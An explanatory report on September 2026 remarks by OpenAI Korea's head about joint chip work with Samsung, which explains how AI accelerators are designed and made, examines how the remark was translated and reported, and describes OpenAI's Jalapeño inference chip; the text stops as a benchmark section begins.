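# OpenAI, Samsung and the manufacture of OpenAI's next AI processors (September 2026)

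## Who does what in making an AI chip

On September 9, 2026, Harrison Kim, general manager of OpenAI Korea, told a press conference in Seoul that OpenAI and Samsung Electronics had made progress in "joint production and research" on OpenAI's next chips (Yang, Reuters, *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*). The remark drew attention because Taiwan's TSMC makes the only processor OpenAI has unveiled so far. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*, took Kim to mean that Samsung would make some of the next ones, and inferred that OpenAI must need a great many. OpenAI Korea said a day later that it had nothing new to announce, and neither company has confirmed an order.

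These processors are accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. OpenAI unveiled its own accelerator, Jalapeño, in June 2026. It is for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, rather than for training. At least four companies are involved in making Jalapeño, and Samsung is a fifth, according to press reports. Several of them could fairly call their share "production," so this section describes each step separately.

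### From architecture to tape-out

The customer first decides the chip's architecture: how many computing cores it has, how much memory sits beside them, how data moves between the two, and how one chip communicates with another. OpenAI did this part itself. According to OpenAI (2026), its engineers started from scratch, drawing on what they knew of the company's models and the software that serves them to users. Engineers then write the architecture as code, which specifies what the circuits do at each tick of the chip's clock but not where the transistors go. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live account of OpenAI's talk at a chip designers' conference, dates the architecture concept to late 2024 and the code freeze to 2025.

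A design partner turns that code into a layout a factory can use, fixing the position of every transistor and wire. The partner must also check that signals arrive on time and that the chip stays within its power budget. For Jalapeño the partner was Broadcom, an American chip company that does this work for several customers. Hertz (2026), in *Meet Jalapeño*, credits Broadcom with the "silicon implementation" and with the networking chips that connect the accelerators. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) similarly attributes the core design to OpenAI, and connectivity and some other areas to Broadcom. Early in the project, Reuters reported that Broadcom was also helping OpenAI secure manufacturing capacity at TSMC, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI taps Broadcom and TSMC to build new AI hardware*.

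Accounts differ over how much credit Broadcom deserves. OpenAI writes that it designed the chip from scratch and that its partners helped to industrialize it. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, calls the chip "jointly developed." The accounts differ largely in emphasis, but Broadcom did the layout, which is the part of a design specific to one factory's technology. Making the same chip at a second manufacturer would mean redoing much of that work.

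Tape-out is the point at which the finished design goes to the foundry, a company or division that manufactures chips designed by others. The design is then used to make the masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer onto silicon. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date Jalapeño's tape-out to November 2025 in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a technical review for the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI advertises nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about sixteen because they start from mid-2024, when OpenAI began to hire the team.

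Design work continues after tape-out. The foundry sends back a first batch of chips, and the engineers look for faults and inefficiencies, then prepare a corrected version. Engineers call each version a stepping. The test results that OpenAI published in August 2026 came from Jalapeño's first stepping, A0. Shan and colleagues report that the second, B0, was already in the factory by then.

### Wafers, dies and yield

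A foundry runs several generations of manufacturing technology, called process nodes, at the same time. They have names such as "3nm" and "2nm." A smaller number means a newer node with denser transistors, but no part of a 3nm chip has to measure three nanometers. Jalapeño uses two variants of TSMC's 3nm node, N3P for the main computing chip and N3E for a smaller chip that handles input and output. TSMC and Samsung each offer a node with "2nm" in its name, but their transistors and layout rules differ, so a layout made for one company's node cannot be used for the other's.

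Manufacturers make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that measure 300 millimeters (12 inches) across at the advanced nodes. The industry, including memory makers, also measures capacity in wafers. TSMC gives its capacity for 2025 as more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers. Samsung (2025) put OpenAI's projected demand for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, at up to 900,000 wafers a month. This often-repeated figure covers only memory, so it doesn't show how many processors OpenAI wants.

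A die is one chip cut from the wafer. Jalapeño's computing die is about as large as a die can be. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimated from a photograph that it measures roughly 25.5 by 33 millimeters, or 840 square millimeters. The most advanced printing machines can expose at most 858 square millimeters in one shot. A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for 84 such dies if no area were wasted. Rectangular dies leave unused space at the wafer's round edge, however, and the usual approximation for that loss reduces the number to about 61.

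Not all of those 61 dies will work. The share that do is called the yield, and it is lower for large dies because a single speck in the wrong place can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have one. A simple model assumes that defects are scattered at random. If D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die in square centimeters, the share of dies with no defects is e^(−DA). Foundries keep the real values of D confidential, so this example uses 0.1 for illustration. At that value, a phone-sized chip of one square centimeter has a yield of about 90 percent. A die of 8.4 square centimeters has a yield of 43 percent, or about 26 defect-free dies per wafer.

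Designers can make some defective dies usable. Jalapeño has what Shan and colleagues call yield harvesting for cores and memory channels, which lets OpenAI switch off a faulty core or channel and use the rest of the die. A customer that pays by the wafer still pays for the unusable dies, so if a rival foundry had half the yield at the same wafer price, the silicon for each working chip would cost twice as much.

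### Memory, packaging and racks

An accelerator can compute only as fast as data reaches it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up data delivery by stacking DRAM dies right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the stack and the processor. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip has six stacks of HBM4, the sixth generation of HBM, which together hold 216 gibibytes, or 36 per stack, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026).

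Samsung is probably the supplier of those stacks. Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (2026) relayed a Korea Economic Daily report that cited unnamed sources. Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's laboratory, call Samsung only the "likely" supplier. In June 2026 OpenAI said Samsung was working with it to supply advanced memory for AI infrastructure, a broader statement that is consistent with the press reports but does not confirm them.

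The next step, advanced packaging, joins the memory to the processor. In CoWoS, TSMC's version, the dies and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin base layer with far finer wiring than a circuit board, and the whole assembly goes onto a carrier. The result is what most people would call the chip. Jalapeño's package appears from pictures to contain the computing die, six HBM stacks, the input/output die and two blank pieces of silicon for mechanical support, according to Tom's Hardware. It also reports that OpenAI's program relies on TSMC for both wafers and packaging. If the memory reports are right, Samsung's stacks go into a package assembled by TSMC, its chief competitor in contract manufacturing.

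Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, supplies board and rack expertise. Each tray holds eight Jalapeños and each rack holds sixteen trays, for a total of 128 accelerators. A second rack beside it holds the conventional processors that feed them. Broadcom's switches connect the accelerators within and across racks. The finished systems go to data centers run by Microsoft and other partners. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in August 2026 and planned to begin deployment by the end of the year (*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026).

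### Samsung's four chip businesses

Samsung Electronics could do nearly all the jobs in this chain, while most of the other companies do one or two. Its semiconductor division, Device Solutions, had sales of about 130 trillion won in 2025 and has three businesses, Memory, Foundry and System LSI, according to Samsung (2026). Samsung also offers chip customers a fourth service, advanced packaging. "Working with Samsung on chips" can therefore mean four different things, and for Jalapeño different companies fill the four roles.

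| Part of Samsung | What OpenAI could get from it | Who does this for Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | HBM and other DRAM | Samsung, by press reports |
| Foundry | Processor dies, to OpenAI's design | TSMC |
| Advanced packaging | Processor and HBM joined in one package | TSMC |
| System LSI | Design work, or a finished chip of Samsung's own design | OpenAI and Broadcom |

Memory is the best-documented part of the relationship between OpenAI and Samsung. In October 2025, OpenAI and several Samsung companies signed a letter of intent, which states that companies plan to do business but normally doesn't include a binding order. The letter made Samsung Electronics a "strategic memory partner" for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. In announcing the letter, Samsung also advertised its foundry and packaging in general terms, without linking either to an OpenAI product.

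The foundry makes chips for outside customers and for other parts of Samsung. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Samsung named products on its new 2nm node and base dies for HBM4 as the foundry's two priorities for 2026. A base die is the bottom layer of an HBM stack, a logic chip (one that computes or controls rather than storing data) that manages the memory above it. If Jalapeño, OpenAI's accelerator, uses Samsung's HBM4, it probably already contains silicon from Samsung's foundry, although OpenAI has placed no known order with that foundry.

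System LSI designs Samsung's own chips, including image sensors and the Exynos processors in some of its phones. In a partnership with System LSI, unlike in a foundry order, Samsung would contribute the design. Wccftech's *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" Earbuds To Use Samsung's 2nm Exynos Chip* describes an unconfirmed rumor of such a partnership, for a consumer gadget that OpenAI is supposedly planning. The earbud chip would not be for data centers, but OpenAI and Samsung would still have worked on it together.

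Samsung could in principle package its own HBM with a processor die made by its own foundry or another company's. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) cites Korean coverage that describes foundry work and packaging as possible extensions of the memory partnership, while cautioning that it is too early to speak of an order.

An announcement that a company is "producing chips with TSMC" leaves little doubt about TSMC's role, because TSMC manufactures what its customers have designed and has no processors of its own to sell against theirs. TSMC dates this business model, known as the dedicated foundry, to its founding in 1987. In 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers. It also packages chips and can build small blocks of memory into a customer's processor, but it sells no memory chips, so it has to bring in HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron.

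TSMC is also a much larger foundry than Samsung. It had sales of $122.5 billion in 2025, or 69.9 percent of the world market, while Samsung came second with $12.6 billion, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Hsiao's *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry that is running out* (2026) describes Samsung's two logic businesses as loss-making, and the company's profits come from elsewhere. A large order from OpenAI would therefore mean far more to Samsung's foundry than to TSMC, which is partly why Kim's brief remarks were so widely reported.

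If OpenAI bought processors from both TSMC and Samsung, it would be double-sourcing, which means buying the same product, or the same kind of product, from two manufacturers. It has already taken a first step toward double-sourcing memory: Yang notes that Samsung and SK Hynix both signed letters of intent to supply Stargate. Memory suits double-sourcing because HBM follows an industry standard, so a customer can design one package to take stacks from two makers. For processors, OpenAI could have Jalapeño made at both foundries, or keep Jalapeño at TSMC and give Samsung a different design. Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenAI had not explained whether Samsung's role involved Jalapeño or another processor.

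## What OpenAI said, and how it was reported

### The press conference

Kim spoke on a Wednesday at a hotel in Seoul's Gangnam district, where OpenAI Korea was marking the first anniversary of its launch. Kim, whose Korean name is Kim Kyung-hoon, heads a country office that sells ChatGPT to companies and works with the government. Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware vice president, leads the chip program. Most of the event covered subjects other than chips. According to Money Today's *OpenAI marks one year since establishment of Korean subsidiary* (2026), Kim talked about corporate customers, a new advertising business, a cybersecurity program named Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released five days before.

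Yang, who covered the event for Reuters, reported the remark that made news. Kim said that one of the areas in which OpenAI and Samsung had "made the most progress and gained the most recognition" was "our joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing." Kim did not elaborate. In the quoted remarks, Kim did not mention Samsung's foundry or a second manufacturer alongside TSMC, or give a chip name, process node, quantity or date.

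In Money Today's account, Kim mentioned the chips almost in passing. Kim had just called Samsung a "global success story" for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for companies, and then listed other things the two companies do together, including chips and Stargate. Kim also said that Samsung had introduced ChatGPT Enterprise for all its employees. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) describes a slightly narrower rollout, which covers everyone at Samsung Electronics in Korea but, outside Korea, only the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances. It is still one of OpenAI's largest corporate deployments. The software contract is relevant here because OpenAI Korea brought it up the next day to explain the remark about chips.

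The English and Korean accounts differ on what Kim said about demand for chips. In Yang's article, Kim expected demand for *memory* chips to keep growing, because faster and more complex computing needs more advanced chips, and called cooperation with South Korean suppliers a priority for the local office. The Korean news site iNews24 published a question-and-answer record of the event by 안 (2026), *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'*. In it, Kim answers a question about how the spread of AI will affect Korea's semiconductor industry by predicting continuing demand for "AI semiconductors" (AI 반도체), a term that can cover accelerators as well as memory. Kim does not use the word "memory" in the answer, which also covers OpenAI's efforts to secure what it needs for future infrastructure and the importance of Korean companies in that supply chain.

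Kim may have discussed memory at some other point, or Reuters may have narrowed the term, which would be natural in a country whose chipmakers mostly sell memory. TrendForce, citing Reuters, wrote that Kim "pointed in particular to" the growing importance of memory. The argument that Kim must have meant memory when speaking of joint production therefore relies partly on a paraphrase.

### The Korean wording

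Kim was almost certainly speaking Korean, so Reuters' phrase "joint production and research" is a translation. Money Today, in the English version on its site, translates it as "joint research on next-generation chip production." Reuters' wording means the two companies are already doing both production and research, while Money Today's means they are studying how to make chips and may not have made any yet.

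The two versions are closer in Korean than they look in English. Korean headlines and business speech often string nouns together without particles, and without a conjunction between the words, "production (생산) and research (연구)" can easily be read as "research into production". A reporter taking notes, or translation software, could change one meaning to the other by adding or dropping a single syllable.

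Reuters's version seems preferable because Yang put the sentence in quotation marks, while Money Today's English text was machine-translated and carries a notice that it may differ from the original. A Korean report published the following afternoon by the news agency Newspim also agrees with Yang. *오픈AI 'AI칩 브레인' 삼성 온다…30일 삼성 AI포럼 기조연설* (서, 2026) refers to 공동 연구·생산, "joint research and production," with a raised dot meaning "and." The same sentence lists memory supply as a further item, which suggests the production is of something other than memory. But 서 was writing about a different event, a forthcoming speech by Ho, and may have taken the phrase from the previous day's coverage.

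The iNews24 record does not include the sentence, perhaps because Kim said it during the presentation and not in answer to a question, so Kim's exact Korean words remain uncertain. Reuters' version is the better supported of the two, but one conjunction is weak evidence for where OpenAI will manufacture its processors.

### Thursday's clarification

Reuters published at least three versions of its article under the same headline. In the earliest, Yang reported that Samsung "did not immediately respond" to a request for comment. In a later version, posted on BNN Bloomberg's site on Wednesday at 8:33 a.m. Eastern time (9:33 p.m. in Seoul), Yang reported that Samsung said it could not confirm information related to customers. Samsung would presumably say this with or without an order, so the reply is very little evidence either way. The company does talk about OpenAI as a customer when the two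 have agreed on an announcement, as they did for memory in 2025.

The most important statement appears only in the third version of the Reuters report. On Thursday, September 10, OpenAI Korea told Reuters that Kim had been speaking in the context of the companies' existing relationship, including Samsung's adoption of ChatGPT and the letter of intent of October 2025. "We have nothing new to announce on this front," it said. Yang placed this directly below Kim's quotation. However, the article kept its September 9 dateline, and websites that had picked up an early version did not necessarily replace it, so someone reading what looks like the same report may not learn that OpenAI had played down the remark.

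OpenAI Korea took back less than the phrase "nothing new" might suggest. It did not withdraw Kim's words, deny that Samsung would make processors, or explain what "production" meant. In Yang's paraphrase, the office was commenting on Kim's reference to expanding collaboration, which is vaguer than joint production. It gave two examples, a software contract that involves no chips and the letter of intent. If OpenAI Korea's account is complete, whatever Kim meant by joint production must be covered by that letter. However, the word "including" allows for other work that the office chose not to list.

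The statement makes it less likely that Kim was disclosing a signed manufacturing contract, because it would be odd and rather misleading to describe such a contract as a general reference to the existing relationship. It is little help in judging whether the two companies are negotiating, because a company in confidential talks with a foundry could also truthfully say that it had nothing new to announce.

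Kim was cautious on the Wednesday about another part of the Samsung relationship. Asked about Stargate Korea, the plan to build AI data centers with the Samsung and SK groups, Kim told reporters that it would have been nice to have more to announce for the anniversary, but that it was still a little early. In 안's record, Kim says the work is taking longer than expected because the data center OpenAI imagined in October 2025 is somewhat different from the one it needs now. Kim hoped to have better news soon. Kim does not mention a foundry in any of the recorded answers.

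### What the letter of intent covered

OpenAI and four Samsung companies announced the letter on October 1, 2025, at Samsung's headquarters in Seoul. Samsung said that Samsung Electronics would supply memory. Samsung SDS, the group's information technology company, would help design, build and run data centers, and would resell ChatGPT Enterprise in Korea. Samsung C&T, whose businesses include construction, and the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries would work with OpenAI on floating data centers, which need no land and cost less to cool but are hard to build. Those two companies would also look into floating power plants.

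Some of Samsung's language could cover more than memory. The letter's stated purpose included developing "future technologies together in relevant fields." Samsung also said its ability to package memory and processors together would let it provide "unique solutions for OpenAI." This is the closest the announcement comes to offering to work on processors for OpenAI, and it concerns packaging rather than the foundry.

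In its own, narrower announcement, OpenAI (2025) said the partnerships covered the supply of advanced memory and data center capacity in Korea. It did not discuss who would manufacture its processors. Only SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, mentioned research on computing hardware in that text, referring to "breakthrough research on next-generation AI computing solutions" with OpenAI. Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee, spoke only generally about collaboration. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that day and described the letter as a partnership on the supply of HBM for Stargate, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Sam Altman*. So the people involved in October 2025 understood the chip part of the deal mainly as a memory deal.

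Samsung and OpenAI described the best-known number in the letter, 900,000 memory wafers a month, differently. Samsung called it a projection of OpenAI's demand, "up to" that level, and promised to help meet it. OpenAI described it as a production target shared by Samsung and SK Hynix, measured in wafer starts, meaning wafers that enter the production line. Neither company attached a date to the figure. Samsung also did not say who had made the projection, although later coverage usually treats it as Samsung's own estimate.

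Taken at face value, the figure comes to 10.8 million wafers a year, compared with TSMC's entire 2025 capacity of a little over 17 million. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, since memory wafers and processor wafers go through different factories. The figure's size helps explain why reporters were ready to believe in very large orders when Kim mentioned production eleven months later.

Letters of intent seldom bind anyone to buy, so this one is also a weak basis for the word "production." If the press reports about Samsung's HBM4 in Jalapeño are right, the memory part had moved beyond the letter by September 2026, but Stargate Korea was still under discussion.

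### From "joint production" to "will make"

The boldest report, *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI* (Shaik, 2026), appeared within hours, and was on the Samsung news site SamMobile by 5:22 p.m. Seoul time on the Wednesday. Its headline presented the claim as fact, and Shaik wrote that OpenAI Korea had confirmed that Samsung would manufacture a custom chip. Shaik thought the chip was probably for inference and a successor to Jalapeño. The article supports the claim of confirmation with no quotes or documents. Nearly everything else in it, from the 28-fold growth in Korean ChatGPT Enterprise users to the role of SK Hynix, also appears in Yang's report, which is very likely the source of the claim. If so, "will manufacture" is Shaik's interpretation of "joint production," and there was no basis for the word "confirming."

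Tom's Hardware was more careful, though not consistently. Its headline has OpenAI saying that the next processors "could be made" at Samsung. The opening sentence is much firmer, stating that Kim revealed that OpenAI "plans to outsource production of at least some of its processors to Samsung Foundry." The sentence the article then quotes from Kim does not mention Samsung Foundry. The next line begins "If the information is accurate" and infers massive volume, which needs separate examination.

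That "if" is a fair warning that Kim's information may be wrong, but the earlier inference, from what Kim said to a plan involving Samsung's foundry, is more doubtful. Even if Kim was entirely accurate about joint production and research, there could still be no plan to have Samsung make a processor.

Other outlets stayed closer to the quotation without asking what it meant. Techzine's *OpenAI and Samsung partner on new AI chips* presented the news as joint research and production of OpenAI's own chips. It interpreted Samsung's refusal to comment as the company "keeping its cards close to its chest," which assumes that Samsung had something to conceal. TechSpot's *Samsung is working with OpenAI on next-generation chips* paraphrased Kim as discussing the companies' work on "chip manufacturing and research," but noted that Kim had not explained Samsung's role. The article was published on September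 10 and did not include OpenAI Korea's clarification.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm with a news service, gave the most useful reading on the first day. Its article, also from September 9, reported Kim's remark and noted that Kim did not specify what Samsung was doing. It also repeated a warning from the Korean outlet MS Today against reading the remark as a foundry order. MS Today pointed out that nobody had disclosed the manufacturer, the process node or the production volume. A foundry announcement would normally include those details, and neither company has provided them in any later statement.

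By Thursday, the contradiction appeared in a single article. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Deepens Samsung Partnership Around Next-Gen AI Chips* (2026) cites SamMobile's claim that Samsung will manufacture a chip, then says that OpenAI had not publicly confirmed Samsung as the maker of its next processor. It also includes OpenAI Korea's statement, but it opens by describing an expansion of joint work on chip research and production, the impression OpenAI Korea had tried to correct.

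| Outlet | Date | Claim about Samsung making OpenAI's processors | OpenAI Korea's clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaik (SamMobile) | September 9 | It will | No |
| Tom's Hardware | September 9 | It could, "if the information is accurate" | No |
| TechSpot | September 10 | Kim did not explain Samsung's role | No |
| TrendForce, citing MS Today | September 9 | Too early to speak of an order | No |
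| Channel Insider | September 10 | OpenAI has not confirmed it | Yes |

Timing explains part of the difference between the reports. Shaik and Tom's Hardware wrote before OpenAI Korea's clarification, so they can't be faulted for omitting it. But TrendForce published the same day, with the same Reuters quotation, and reached a much more cautious conclusion. Kim had left out details, above all which Samsung business was involved, and the bolder outlets, with no additional evidence, assumed the most newsworthy possibility.

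The number of articles is not strong evidence of a manufacturing deal either. The English-language reports that name a source for the chip remark cite Reuters, and none of them quotes a Samsung engineer, a supplier or a contract in support of a foundry order. The coverage repeats one sentence from one executive, and some articles overstate it.

### After September

Ho, OpenAI's hardware chief, had two public reasons to visit Samsung that autumn. The first, reported by Newspim, was a keynote Ho was due to give at Samsung's AI forum on September 30. The second was a trip with Altman. *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* (박, 2026), in the Korean technology newspaper ETNews, reports that Altman arrived on October 30 for a two-day visit, the first in a year, and brought Ho and executives responsible for personnel, sales and the Asia-Pacific region.

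Altman had lunch with Chey and managers from SK Hynix and SK Telecom. 박 wrote that what they discussed was not known, but presumed it included HBM and data centers. Altman was with Samsung the next day. A photograph supplied by OpenAI shows him giving a small keyboard, named after OpenAI's coding tool Codex, to Song Yong-ho, who heads the AI center in Samsung's chip division. The photograph is consistent with a visit to either a software customer or a chip supplier.

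Ho's presence suggests that hardware was on the agenda, but it is poor evidence for a foundry order because the same trip included a visit to SK Hynix, which OpenAI wants as a memory supplier. By early December 2026 neither OpenAI nor Samsung had publicly confirmed that Samsung would manufacture an OpenAI processor, and neither had ruled it out.

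## OpenAI's accelerator program and its state in September 2026

When Kim spoke of "the next-generation chips we are developing," OpenAI had one accelerator, Jalapeño, running in its laboratories. A second generation was well into development and a third was in its early stages. OpenAI was not yet using any of them to serve customers. These stages matter for interpreting Kim's remark because a company has to choose a foundry well before it finishes designing a chip.

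### From early reports to Jalapeño

Ho, the head of hardware, says the program began when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, decided that infrastructure would set AI companies apart. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Ho said the two wanted to lower the cost of inference and had talked to several startups before turning to him.

News of the project leaked long before OpenAI confirmed it. Neowin relayed an early report that OpenAI was working with the chip designers Broadcom and Marvell on chips that TSMC would make at 3nm and later on A16, a more advanced node. The report also included a rumor that OpenAI had tailored a chip to its video generator, Sora. The report was right about Broadcom and 3nm, but later accounts of Jalapeño give Marvell no role, and the chip OpenAI built is for language models. The report is therefore unreliable evidence of which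 node OpenAI will use after 3nm, although it is one of the few public hints.

In early 2025 Reuters reported in more detail, according to TechSpot's summary, that OpenAI would send its first design to TSMC within months and begin mass production in 2026, and that Ho, who had left Google more than a year earlier, led a team of 40. *Openai in house chip development*, a Verge article reposted on thevergetoday.pages.dev, adds from the same report that the chip would use TSMC's 3nm technology and have high-bandwidth memory and extensive networking. The team had doubled from 20 people in the preceding months. OpenAI planned to deploy the chip on a "limited scale" at first, mostly to run models, and then develop more advanced versions.

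Nearly all of this fits Jalapeño except the date, since the design went to TSMC only in November 2025. OpenAI says it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, so work began in about February 2025, roughly when Reuters reported that the design was almost done. Perhaps Reuters' sources were too optimistic, or OpenAI reworked an earlier design. The report was well sourced, but its prediction of a tape-out "in the coming months" was off by most of a year, and similar reports about the second generation may also be wrong about timing.

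OpenAI and Broadcom made their partnership official in October 2025 with an agreement to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators. AI companies often measure data centers by electrical power because power limits how many chips a data center can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Broadcom plans to start deploying racks in the second half of 2026 and continue through the end of 2029, according to TheStreet Pro's *Broadcom and OpenAI Make an AI Chip Splash with Jalapeño*.

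The agreement is very large even by industry standards. Reuters (2025) cited Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, more than half of it for Nvidia's products. At that price, 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion to $600 billion, though OpenAI hopes its own chips will be cheaper than Nvidia's. Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at eMarketer, told Reuters that the 2026 start was aggressive and that OpenAI would probably need several sources of funding, including new funding rounds and support from Microsoft. The 10 gigawatts is therefore best treated as a goal that depends on financing, and estimating the number of chips it represents requires further assumptions.

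OpenAI unveiled its Jalapeño chip on June 24, 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, and its president, Charlie Kawwas, delivered one to Altman and Brockman. OpenAI said that engineering samples were running at the clock speed and power planned for production, and that early tests showed performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art." It gave no figures to support this, and Tom's Hardware advised readers to be skeptical of the claims. OpenAI published figures in a post on August 25, as did Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis in a review, around the time of OpenAI's talk at the Hot Chips conference.

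Neither of OpenAI's two announcements mentions TSMC or a process node. The June announcement credits Broadcom and Celestica, and the August post mentions neither company. Reuters, SemiAnalysis, TechInsights and others all report that TSMC makes the chip at 3nm, so there is little reason to doubt it. But OpenAI evidently does not usually name its foundry, so its silence about who will make the next chip is weak evidence for or against Samsung.

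### How the chip works

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answer a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory and use it on thousands of them. How fast the chip can multiply usually limits the speed of prefill.

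In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights from memory again at every step. It also has to read the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the tokens so far, which grows as the conversation gets longer. The multipliers are idle much of the time because memory bandwidth is the main limit.

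Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model with a trillion four-bit weights, which takes up about half a terabyte. That is too much for one Jalapeño, so several chips share the model. A rack of 128 Jalapeños can read more than a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) per second from its memory, enough to read the whole model 2,000 times a second. At Hot Chips, OpenAI estimated a ceiling of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for a single user, according to ServeTheHome. OpenAI conceded that the real system falls well short of this because data take time to cross a chip, cores compete for the same memory, and some cores have to wait for others to finish.

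Jalapeño's designers tried to reduce that waiting by keeping data close to the cores that use it. Each of the chip's 64 core slices is paired with its own slice of the HBM, which it can read over a short, fast path. Software assigns weights and parts of the KV cache to these memory slices in advance, so that most reads stay local. Cores combine their partial results over a dedicated network, and a more flexible general network carries the remaining traffic.

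On a GPU, by contrast, each request for data passes through a complicated shared memory system. The delays are long, but a GPU can hide them by doing a lot of other work in the meantime. This works well when it serves many users at once, but less well when a few users want very fast answers and there isn't enough other work to fill the gaps. Shan and colleagues think the local design could give Jalapeño a big advantage in that case.

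Each core multiplies numbers in a systolic array, a grid of small multipliers through which data move in step. Google's TPU accelerators also use systolic arrays. Working from OpenAI's patents, TechInsights describes a "weight-stationary" array, in which the weights stay in place while the inputs move through the grid. A large grid wastes capacity when a model's tables of numbers don't fill it. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño can handle smaller tables than the TPU can without a sudden loss of speed.

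The design makes programming harder in one respect. Most other accelerators let software schedule each movement of data explicitly, but Jalapeño's cores depend on prefetching, in which the hardware fetches data before the core needs them. Prefetching helps only if the right data arrive in time, so programmers need to carefully tune each kernel, a program for one operation. Some of OpenAI's kernels run to about 3,000 lines. The company uses its coding tool, Codex, to search for fast versions, and says that for selected parts of one model the results ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by its experts. TechInsights still considers the software's immaturity a weakness.

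OpenAI also chose to use the same chip for prefill and decode. The common alternative is to divide the machines into two pools, one for each phase, and tune them separately. Shan and colleagues were surprised by OpenAI's choice, because Nvidia and AMD systems gain a good deal from the split. OpenAI's reason is that the mix of work keeps changing. Long documents with short answers leave the decode pool idle, and short questions with long answers leave the prefill pool idle. Splitting the phases also means moving the KV cache from one pool to the other. On Jalapeño the cache stays in place, and the chip switches off the blocks that a phase does not need.

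Shan and colleagues find this persuasive but note that separate pools can still be better where demand is large, stable and predictable. OpenAI's demand is large, so the choice is a bet that it will not be stable. If the bet is right, OpenAI needs one design in great numbers instead of two designs in smaller numbers. That simplifies manufacturing, and any split between foundries would involve making the same chip at both or giving the second foundry a different generation.

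### Specifications

OpenAI has confirmed most of Jalapeño's main specifications in its August post or the Hot Chips talk, but it has not confirmed the process node.

| Property | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 700 watts | OpenAI |
| Highest sustained power in the tests | 550 watts or less | OpenAI |
| Memory | 216 GiB of HBM4 | Hot Chips talk, via ServeTheHome |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 terabytes per second | Hot Chips talk, via ServeTheHome |
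| Peak arithmetic with 4-bit numbers | 13.4 petaflops | Hot Chips talk, via ServeTheHome |
| Clock speed | 1.7 GHz, with 1.8 GHz planned | Tom's Hardware |
| Node of the computing die | TSMC N3P | Shan and colleagues |

A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. It is not entirely clear which version of the chip reaches 13.4 petaflops. Shan and colleagues attribute the figure to B0, the corrected version that was still in the factory in August, and expect B0 to deliver about 25 percent more performance per watt than the A0 chips OpenAI tested. Tom's Hardware also gives 13.4 petaflops but does not distinguish between the two versions.

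Jalapeño's raw speed is unremarkable. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the processor in its GB300 systems, reaches 15 petaflops on comparable arithmetic, and Tom's Hardware wrote that Jalapeño's numbers "barely look impressive" beside it. But the GB300 package is rated at 1,400 watts, twice Jalapeño's power, so Jalapeño delivers about 19 teraflops per watt and Blackwell Ultra about 11. Nvidia's newer generation, Rubin, is much closer. Shan and colleagues put each Rubin computing die, which is similar in size to Jalapeño's and uses the same node, at 17.5 petaflops and 900 to 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 teraflops per watt. By these ratings, Jalapeño is well ahead of Blackwell Ultra in efficiency and about level with the most efficient version of Rubin.

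Jalapeño's memory, which Samsung probably supplies, is fast even for HBM4. Shan and colleagues calculate that each data pin carries about 10 gigabits per second, slightly more than the 9.6 in Nvidia's Rubin. They also note that Google's and Amazon's accelerator programs, both much older than OpenAI's, had not yet adopted HBM4.

### The August benchmarks

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. The tests used three models with public weights: OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 with 670 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with a trillion. OpenAI had not designed the chip around any of them. Each request had a prompt of nominally 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

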